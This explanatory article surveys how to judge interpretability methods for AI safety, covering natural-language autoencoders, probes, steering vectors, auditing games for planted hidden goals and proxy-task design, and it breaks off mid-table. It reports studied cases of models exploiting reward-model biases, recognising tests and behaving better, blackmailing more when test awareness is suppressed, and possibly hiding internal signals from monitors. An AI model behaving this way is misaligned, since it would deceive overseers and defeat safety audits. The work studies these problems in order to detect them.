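# Judging whether interpretability methods are useful for AI safety

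## What it means for an interpretability method to be useful

Interpretability research tries to show what happens inside an AI model. Developers design the training process of a large language model, but its abilities come out of that process, and in almost every case nobody can explain how the trained model arrives at a given answer. An interpretability method uses the model's internal state to explain, predict or change its behaviour. Safety researchers want such methods because ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

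Suppose a developer is about to release a model and has a tool that describes the model's internal state in English. On several safety tests, the tool's descriptions indicate that the model suspects the scenario is staged, but the model's answers never mention this. The developer can rerun the tests, delay the release or go ahead, and the choice depends on how much to rely on the tool.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it faced the question of what makes an interpretability method useful. The auditors used a tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Its output helped them trace real faults, but it also included obviously false statements about the text the model was reading.

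### The tools

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. For example, when the model processes "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", each layer computes one list for "carrot" and another for "grab". The tools below all need white-box access, which means access to the model's internals, such as its activations. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

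A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects examples that differ in the concept, runs them through the model, records the activations and trains the classifier to tell the groups apart. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a report by the interpretability startup Goodfire on its own product research, describes probes that detect reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend) while the model is working. A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but the model may not use that information, a known weakness described in the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

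A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. One way to find such a vector is to run the model on two prompts that differ in only one way and take the difference between the activations. In the Opus 4.6 audit, one prompt stated that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt did not. Adding the resulting vector made signs of test awareness more frequent, and subtracting it made them less frequent.

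A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. The features don't come with names, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "chocolate in recipes".

A circuit is a set of model parts that carry out a computation together. Researchers can map one with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. The Opus 4.6 auditors made such a graph for a case in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from an answer the model had computed before it called the tool outweighed an "ends in 92"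 feature on the tool's result.

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one on about a million examples, including yes/no questions about a text and exercises in predicting neighbouring words. As an illustration, they gave it activations from a model playing Taboo, which had to lead the user to the secret word "tree" without writing it. When they asked the oracle about these activations, its answers gave both the model's goal and the word.

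A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) works without questions. It consists of two language models that train together. The verbalizer turns one activation *h* into a short text *z*. The reconstructor sees only *z* and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation, AR(*z*), lies close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

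FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), NLAs differ from SAEs in using an English description in place of a learned dictionary. When Opus 4.6 was given the line about the carrot, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the rhyming line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text (and the related words to match), rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

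Nothing in the reconstruction score rewards a text for being true.

### True, helpful, reliable enough

People who call an interpretability method useful may mean that its explanations are true of the model, that it improves performance on some task, or that its known error rates are low enough to justify basing a specified safety decision on it. Evidence for one of these claims is often taken as evidence for the others, but there are now good examples of each being true without the others.

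An explanation can be true without being useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an auditing game, a test in which investigators try to find a model's planted behaviour without being told what it is. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a liking for recipes with chocolate. The investigator, an AI agent, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature for chocolate in recipes, and the model did tend to add chocolate to recipes. But the agent's main task was to find the aim behind all the model's odd habits, and the SAE did not reliably raise its success rate. In earlier work, an SAE trained on the model's own training data did help, so this result concerns SAEs trained on generic text.

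NLAs were useful in the same game even though many of their statements are false. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the planted training data found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in fewer than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. NLA texts often contain invented details. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. The agents could still benefit because the themes tend to be right even when the details are wrong, and a statement that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

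More training does not seem to make these explanations more accurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with the standard training recipe, the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat in their Claude models as usefulness grew.

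These error counts cover only statements about the input text, which a reader can check against the text. An audit depends on statements about what the model suspects or intends, and no document exists to check those against. For a developer, this is probably the most serious difficulty. A good reconstruction score is weak reassurance that such statements are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports an artificial setting with exact ground truth in which the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is evidence against a code in their models. Even a text without such a code can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural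 Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Activation oracles raise a related doubt. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, so a correct answer may not reflect anything the model had worked out.

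A method can also help without being reliable enough to act on. On a set of 20 Taboo models, the activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues found the secret word with 21% accuracy, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That is a fivefold gain, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. A calculation based on the NLA figures from the auditing game leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the tool finds such an aim in 15% of the cases where one exists and never raises a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90), or about 8.6%. Repeated runs that found nothing would lower it further, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason. But the developer would also have to recognise the correct report among the wrong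 ones, whereas the graders in the game knew the answer beforehand.

A correct explanation of one part of a model does not give assurance about the whole model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, claims about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the old model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee because, for example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. This objection would hold even if all of Cammarata's labels were correct.

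Showing that a problem is absent requires much more of an interpretability tool than showing that one is present, because a claim of absence depends on how often the tool misses things. Anthropic has published both kinds of claim. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment.

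### The safety jobs

How reliable an interpretability method must be depends on its use. Four uses come up repeatedly in the safety literature, and the acceptable errors differ greatly between them.

Auditing for hidden aims means investigating a model, usually before release, for motives that it does not disclose. A false lead wastes some of the auditors' time, but missing a hidden aim may be much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a workflow that suits this kind of audit, in which NLAs generate hypotheses quickly and slower methods, such as attribution graphs, test them.

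Monitoring means reading a model's activations while it serves users. NLAs are poorly suited to this because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. Probes take little enough compute, and Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses them to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. False alarms matter much more in monitoring than in an audit. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will raise ten thousand false alarms for every million harmless conversations it reads.

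Interpretability methods have had their clearest success so far in finding the causes of bad behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's texts referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. The NLA did not have to be reliable for this, because the researchers could check their suspicion against the training data.

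The remaining use is to repair tests that a model has recognised as tests. A model that suspects it is being evaluated may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the result hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, NLA texts showed signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding actions, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on real conversations. The measure is rough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign, and on a blackmail test this gave a lower rate than counting the model's open statements of suspicion. They therefore recommend the measure for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

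One possible fix is to rewrite the prompts. The researchers recast exam questions as messages a chemist might send from the lab, and measured suspicion fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations they tried. Another is to suppress the model's representation of being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that doing this to Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misbehaviour, notably cooperation with harmful system prompts. The ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppression damaged a real safeguard. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

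Some lists are longer than this one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) also includes editing a model's mechanisms, predicting what the model will do in new situations, and extracting knowledge that it has and people do not. The paper also defines understanding a network's decision-making in practical terms, as the ability to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

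### Early calls for better tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Safety was one of their examples, since nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. They sorted evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people on the real task, for example by having doctors make diagnoses with and without them. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property like sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought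 this last level most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated that kind of model.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that a research claim should match the type of evaluation behind it, and this rule still works well for sorting recent results. An NLA's reconstruction score is a formal measure, so by itself it supports claims about reconstruction. The auditing game is much closer to the real task, but it falls outside the paper's scheme in one respect, because the investigator was an AI agent. It is therefore unclear how much the same tool would help a human auditor.

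In 2022, Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks and judged the research largely unproductive. In their view, too many papers treated hypotheses as conclusions. A researcher would look at a picture of what excites a neuron, note that it resembles some object, and consider the matter settled. The reviewers thought it was better to confirm a prediction, and better still to produce an explanation that an engineer can use, for example to find a bug or change a behaviour predictably. They also objected to cherry-picking and asked researchers to report results on randomly or adversarially chosen tasks. No widely accepted benchmark existed at the time, but they endorsed one that other researchers had proposed, in which an adversary implants flaws in a model and methods are scored on how well they help people find them.

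Auditing games put much of that proposal into practice, but the broader complaint may still hold. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from the same year as the NLA work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer at all. They write that it is still unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural testing handles badly.

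## Choosing a task that stands in for the safety goal

The failures that worry safety researchers most would occur in AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to test interpretability methods on substitute tasks. A good result on a substitute task is evidence that a method will help with the real problem only to the extent that the task resembles that problem.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out a procedure for choosing the substitute task. Neel Nanda's interpretability team published it in December 2025, after giving up its earlier aim of reverse-engineering networks, or working out a near-complete account of their computations. The team wrote that progress toward this aim had been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and reason at length. It also regretted spending months of 2024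 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without learning much about what they were good for.

### From a safety goal to a measurable task

The procedure starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One such theory is that developers need to catch models that scheme, meaning they pursue their own aims while deceiving the people who oversee them. That is too broad to guide an experiment, so the researcher narrows it to a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star. The North Star usually still concerns future models, so the researcher also picks a proxy task, which gives an objective result on a current model.

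The post contains several such chains, and the first two below share a theory of change.

| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an AI that schemes | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a known goal into a model and see whether investigators who do not know it can find it |
| Catch an AI that schemes | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in naturally occurring cases, such as a model's answer when someone asks whether it faked its tests |
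| Measure how aligned future models are | Stop models from acting differently under test | Suppress a test-aware behaviour in a current model |
| Improve fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Control what a model learns when its data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove | Train on data in which every example has the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

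The day after the post appeared, Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why a project needs both a North Star and a proxy task. Researchers fool themselves easily, and an objective task protects them from false insights, while the North Star protects them from true but useless ones. A proxy task matters only as evidence about something else, whereas in applied interpretability the task itself, such as catching misuse of a product today, is the objective.

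The team judges a proxy by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had moved closer to the safety goal, and looks for a different proxy if it wouldn't. Reconstruction error failed this test because nobody could say what a lower but non-zero error meant for any safety goal.

The test can also be put as a calculation. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 10% chance of helping with the North Star, and expects a method that helps to pass the proxy task 80% of the time. Let *p* be the chance that a method that does not help passes anyway. Then

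P(helps | passes) = 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × *p*)

If *p* is 10%, a pass raises the researcher's estimate from 10% to 47%, but if *p* is 60%, a pass raises it only to 13%. A proxy's value therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to pass for reasons unrelated to the goal.

### Finding hidden goals, worked through

The proxy task in the first row of the table is an auditing game, and researchers often call the model with the planted goal a model organism. Running the game with and without an interpretability method shows how much the method helps. The game seems at first to pass the team's test, because a real auditor would also face a model with an undisclosed goal.

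Even so, Google DeepMind calls the task far from a perfect proxy. In the original game, the investigators received a dataset that included a small fraction of documents from the fine-tuning that planted the goal. Those documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody planted would probably have no such documents to find. The dataset raises *p* in the calculation above. Experimenters can withhold it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in part of their auditing game.

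The model itself may also differ from a future system, which would acquire its goal during ordinary training, and that may leave different traces than deliberate fine-tuning does. The DeepMind team is similarly wary of open-ended research on constructed models, because an investigator can easily end up studying quirks that appear nowhere else.

One commenter on the post took nearly the opposite view, arguing that future systems will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, so a model built to have these properties may resemble them more closely than a current model with a naturally occurring problem does. The commenter's example was the prefill attack, in which a tester forces a model's answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets the model continue. Prefill attacks may work now only because current models do not check for them. An experimenter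 could give a model knowledge of the attack and test which methods still extract its secret. The reply was that constructed models are fine for testing one narrow phenomenon researchers expect to meet, but that a real model with the same problem is better when one exists. For hidden goals, a constructed model has a strong advantage because the people who built it know what the goal is.

The investigators' position is unrealistic too. They know there is a goal to find, so the game does not measure how often they would report a hidden goal in a model that has none. Including models without a planted goal would fix that. The investigators also have graders who can recognise a correct report. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, points out in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that someone who extracts a secret from a model may have no independent way to verify it.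 The model may produce a false confession, an apparent secret that it does not believe.

Finally, the investigators can read and understand everything the model writes, which may not be true for a system much more capable than they are. The DeepMind team suggests simulating that situation by barring investigators from looking at the model's outputs and only letting them show the outputs to a weaker model.

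### When the score stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The DeepMind post illustrates this for proxy tasks with a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" before it answers. This detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look for flaws in their proxies regularly by asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, what the metric leaves out and what happens on different data, and to change the proxy if it no longer tracks the goal.

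The weakness of this advice is that researchers following it could still miss a poor proxy. Nobody can measure the North Star directly to check the proxy against it, and the recommended questions only reveal failures that somebody thinks of. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies as one of the field's open problems.

In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks describes how he and his colleagues tried to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Their method, SHIFT, identified the units in a language model that seemed related to gender and disabled them. Marks later learned that a much simpler approach, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training, was competitive on the same task. This made SHIFT's score much weaker evidence that the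 method removes a concept. Marks says he will suspect SHIFT of being "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task on which deleting words fails and SHIFT succeeds.

His standard suggests a routine check for drift. The researcher writes down the most mundane explanation of a method's success and builds a second task that the method would fail if that explanation were right. For the lie detector, the second task would use lies that the model tells without mentioning that it is lying.

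Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a more formal version in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They ask researchers to state exactly which quantity an experiment estimates, which rival explanations the evidence leaves open, and under what conditions the result should carry over. For example, if a model refuses more requests after a researcher changes its activations, this supports the claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the effect would hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They offer this approach as a complement to proxy tasks, since it helps specify when success on a proxy should generalise. For a system that nobody has built, though, researchers must partly guess the conditions, and stating them clearly does not test them.

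When every available proxy is poor, the DeepMind team thinks it is usually better to wait. One example is deception by models that reason in vectors instead of text. The team considers this problem extremely important but is too unsure what those models will look like to study it productively. It also thinks it would be reasonable to delay research on lie detection until there are better natural examples of models lying.

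### Tasks that call for a look inside

A proxy can track its goal well and still be a poor test of interpretability. Marks's rule of thumb in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* is that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning on a problem that is easy to elicit and detect from a model's inputs and outputs, because developers can collect examples, score the model's behaviour and train it to do better. He puts flattery of users and resistance to jailbreaks in this group. Researchers should look instead for problems where a structural obstacle prevents this approach.

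The people overseeing a model may not know enough to judge what it does. For example, a coding model might knowingly exploit flaws in its tests so subtly that human reviewers miss it. A method that reads out the model's own knowledge could help in such cases. Lie detection is a natural proxy task, but it is informative only on cases where asking the model to label each statement fails. Marks warns that, in the studies he knows of, asking would have been a very strong competitor.

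In other cases the necessary data are out of reach. Marks adapts an example from medicine in which all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier trained on them learns to recognise the hospital, and fixing the data might mean moving sick patients. The safety version is a model that behaves well on every input its testers can construct but would misbehave if it detected a real opportunity. The task is to distinguish this model from a trustworthy one that gives the same outputs on those inputs. Behavioural tests cannot do this, but the two models may still differ in what they compute.

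Marks's proof of concept is the original hidden-goal game. Interpretability tools indicated that a single idea lay behind the model's odd habits, which could have been unrelated quirks. He concedes that some purely behavioural techniques also worked well in that game, so it is weak evidence that looking inside the model was necessary.

### Focused and exploratory projects

Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of project by when the proxy task comes in. A focused project starts with one and works on it until something succeeds. In the fine-tuning project from the table, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang went through several failed ideas and candidate datasets before they found that they could remove the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts during training. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Marks reports that in a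 later test, a model trained with this method learned to write such code but was up to ten times less misaligned than after standard training.

In an exploratory project, the researcher follows their curiosity and looks for a proxy task at the end. The team worries that a finding can be satisfying without being true or important, so it recommends starting in a setting that resembles future systems in several respects, such as reasoning models or cases of deception by deployed models. Toy models and very small language models do not qualify, and the team holds projects on them to a higher standard.

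The researcher should also set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which is ambitious, and allows more when experiments are slow. Every few days, the researcher should ask what the main idea is. At the deadline, they should ideally talk to someone outside the project. A researcher who has not found a proxy task by then can extend the time once, with a new limit, or try another approach to the same problem.

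The final check can be a single prediction that intervention X will have effect Y. A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Given that first word, the base model could continue quite well. The researchers inferred that reasoning training had largely taught the model when to use behaviors it already had. To test this, they let the base model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

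The team asks that this check not be phrased purely in interpretability terms. Its example of weak evidence is that an SAE feature has a causal role and that the feature's top examples suggest it represents awareness of being tested. Stronger evidence would be that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail, because a sceptic who distrusts feature labels can still count blackmail attempts.

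Marks gives a further reason in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. By definition, only an interpretability technique can achieve a goal such as "find a circuit for this behaviour", so it cannot be compared with other kinds of methods. A technique can also appear to achieve such a goal when it hasn't. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, looked convincing until researchers applied them to a network with random weights and got maps that looked just as good.

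An effect on the model's behaviour does not prove that the interpretation is correct either. A vector meant to suppress test awareness might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and raise the blackmail rate because of those instead. The DeepMind team does not think this happened in the case it discusses, but says that researchers must check for it. The prediction must also be non-trivial, since many vectors will disrupt a model's habit of answering "I don't know". The team still took it seriously when another project found SAE features that did this, because that project had searched for features that tracked whether the model recognised a person or thing, without any reference to refusing.

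### Using the task only as a final check

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic does similar work, is wary of relying on objective tasks during the research. According to the DeepMind post, which he helped with, his team takes an interesting question or strange behaviour and tries everything on it until they understand what is going on. They often turn the insight into an objective task afterwards.

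A project led by Christina Lu began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found that the direction of greatest variation in their data seemed to correspond to the model's assistant role. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it resist jailbreaks better and flatter less, without becoming less capable. The post acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a proxy task.

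Lindsey's team also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested, and there a target could have misled them. They began by asking what the model would do if it believed it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that simply causes blackmail. Stopping the model from mentioning tests was too loose a target, because several vectors did that without inducing any blackmail.

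Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team to its research taste and its early access to new models and private training data, where an investigator is likely to find something. It expects that most researchers lack these advantages and thinks they should keep the time limits. The evidence on both sides is a few successful projects, which gives little indication of how many explorations of either kind failed.

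### The dispute with ambitious interpretability

Some critics think proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh distinguishes between learning something about the model and improving a safety metric. He expects a field that values both to favor the metric, because progress on it is easier to show. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against black-box methods, so only research that beats those methods survives. His example is the natural-language autoencoder (NLA). Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, so the tool offers no mechanistic understanding, and it might mislead a monitor by describing thoughts the model never had.

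The DeepMind post partly answers this. A project that contributes a method has to beat simpler methods, but one that contributes understanding only has to make a non-trivial prediction that comes true. In the reasoning-model project, for example, the team did not think it very important to compare its way of finding differences with other ways. But the post also says that most safety-relevant contributions are in practice about methods, because facts about today's models are seldom useful in themselves, and this supports much of yogesh's argument. His example is less persuasive about safety, since NLAs helped agents find planted aims even though the NLAs made false statements. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) takes a middle position. It proposes judging interpretability research partly by what its explanations enable people to do, while still valuing purely exploratory work.

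Another objection is that breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for impact. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with Galileo, who impressed the Venetian senate by spotting distant ships with his telescope and then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use. A reader objected that Galileo was already absorbed in the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. With that correction, Galileo's work closely resembles a well-chosen exploratory project.

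Marks imagines Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defending his work to the head of AT&T. He prefers that Shannon point to a problem, even a toy one, that nobody can solve without the theory. One commenter thought the theory's elegance was the best predictor of its wide use. Marks replied that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, but granted that once a theory has enough applications, its elegance is stronger evidence than one more application.

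The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to do it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. The post's argument is about which project the next researcher should choose. The team expects that the field already does too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

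Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after the DeepMind post, is the most developed defence of full reverse-engineering. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer did not know were wrong. He thinks this matters most when behaviour alone cannot distinguish between hypotheses, as with scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety technique works can better predict when it will stop working. This is the best answer to proxy drift, because it gives a reason besides the proxy score to expect a result to carry over.

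Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. For example, researchers can switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour contained over two dozen attention heads (units that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. His team's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the newer circuits come from models his team trained to be easier to interpret. He also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics researchers can devise. He sees this as room for progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far off.

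A commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if it aims only for more robust answers than pragmatic methods give. Other parts of a network also compensate when a researcher disables one (self-repair), so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the disabled part does.

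The strongest counter-argument came from another commenter, who thinks there is a limit to what pragmatic tools can do. When developers use a signal from inside the model to correct it, they create an incentive for the model to hide the signal. Understanding the cause of a problem might let developers fix it at the root, and might be harder for a model to evade. This commenter also wants pragmatic work to continue, and considers an ambitious project promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five years, so much of the disagreement is about time. The claim that pragmatic tools are limited is easier to test, because developers could train a model against the signal from a particular tool and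 measure how much training it takes before the tool stops working.

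## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A method can do well on a proxy task for reasons that have nothing to do with its explanation of the model, so researchers have to check the explanation separately. They have tended to judge SAEs by how well they rebuild activations, circuits by whether they reproduce a behaviour, and steering vectors by how much they change one, although people use all three to steer models. Barez and colleagues propose five checks that apply to any method. They hope to discourage papers that show selected examples, leave out failures, or omit comparisons with random activations and single neurons.

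### The five checks

Most checks rely on activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activations of certain parts with reference activations, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The reference activations usually come from a run on an altered prompt, though some researchers use zeros or averages. If the model's behaviour changes, those parts affected it.

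The formulas need a few symbols. *S* is the set of parts under test, such as the attention heads in a circuit. *B* is the behaviour, which a set of prompts represents. *M* is a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour, averaged over those prompts. M(all) is the score of the untouched model, M(−S) the score after the researcher replaces the activations of *S*, and M(S) the score after the researcher replaces everything except *S*. The effect of *S* on *B* is then

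s(S, B) = M(all) − M(−S)

Attribution faithfulness is how closely the importance a method assigns to each part of a model matches the effect of patching that part. Patching every part of a large model takes too long, so many methods estimate the effects from gradients. To check the estimates, the researcher patches the parts of interest and computes the correlation and the average gap between estimated and measured effects. Both are needed because a method that estimates every effect at twice its true size has a perfect correlation but a large gap.

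Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the explanation accounts for. For methods that rebuild activations, such as SAEs, Barez and colleagues use loss recovery:

LR = (L_rebuilt − L_removed) / (L_original − L_removed)

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_rebuilt is the loss after the researcher swaps in the rebuilt activations, and L_removed is the loss after the researcher overwrites the activations with zeros, averages or random noise. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, loss recovery is (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0), or 95%. The result depends heavily on L_removed. If overwriting with averages instead of zeros gives a loss of 4.0, the same SAE recovers only 80%. For a circuit, the researcher can measure the share of prompts on which patching it changes the score by at least a chosen amount.

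A finding is stable if it survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, slightly different settings or paraphrased prompts. For SAEs, researchers can test this by pairing features from two training runs by similarity and checking how well they match. Barez and colleagues want papers to report fragile findings as well as robust ones.

Causal validity has three scores:

Necessity(S, B) = 1 − M(−S) / M(all)

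Sufficiency(S, B) = M(S) / M(all)

Specificity(S, B) = |s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|

Necessity is the fraction of the score that disappears when the researcher replaces *S*. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when only *S* works normally. The sum in the specificity formula runs over behaviours *B′*, which include *B* and some control behaviours that *S* should not affect. A specificity near 1 means that patching *S* changes little apart from *B*.

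Human interpretability is the degree to which people can use the explanation. Researchers compare how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation and when they don't. They can make the same comparison for fixing the model's errors, and can check whether different readers interpret an explanation the same way.

The framework has no agreed thresholds for passing its checks. Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, that running all five checks may take too many resources in large studies, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another.

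### A worked example

Suppose a researcher studies how a small model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary". A logit is the raw number the model gives to a candidate next word, and the score *M* is the gap between the logits for the two names. The model has 144 attention heads and scores 4.0. The researcher proposes that a circuit of ten heads detects the repeated name and pushes the answer away from it. All these figures are invented.

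When the researcher replaces the activations of these ten heads with activations from sentences about other people, the score falls to 1.0, so necessity is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75. Replacing the other 134 heads and keeping the circuit gives 3.4, so sufficiency is 3.4/4.0 = 0.85. These numbers mean little by themselves, because replacing any ten heads might lower the score. The researcher therefore runs both tests on many random sets of ten heads. On average, replacing a random set gives a score of 3.8 and keeping only a random set gives 0.2, so necessity and sufficiency are both 0.05, far below the circuit's 0.75 and 0.85.

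| Set of ten heads | M(−S) | Necessity | M(S) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
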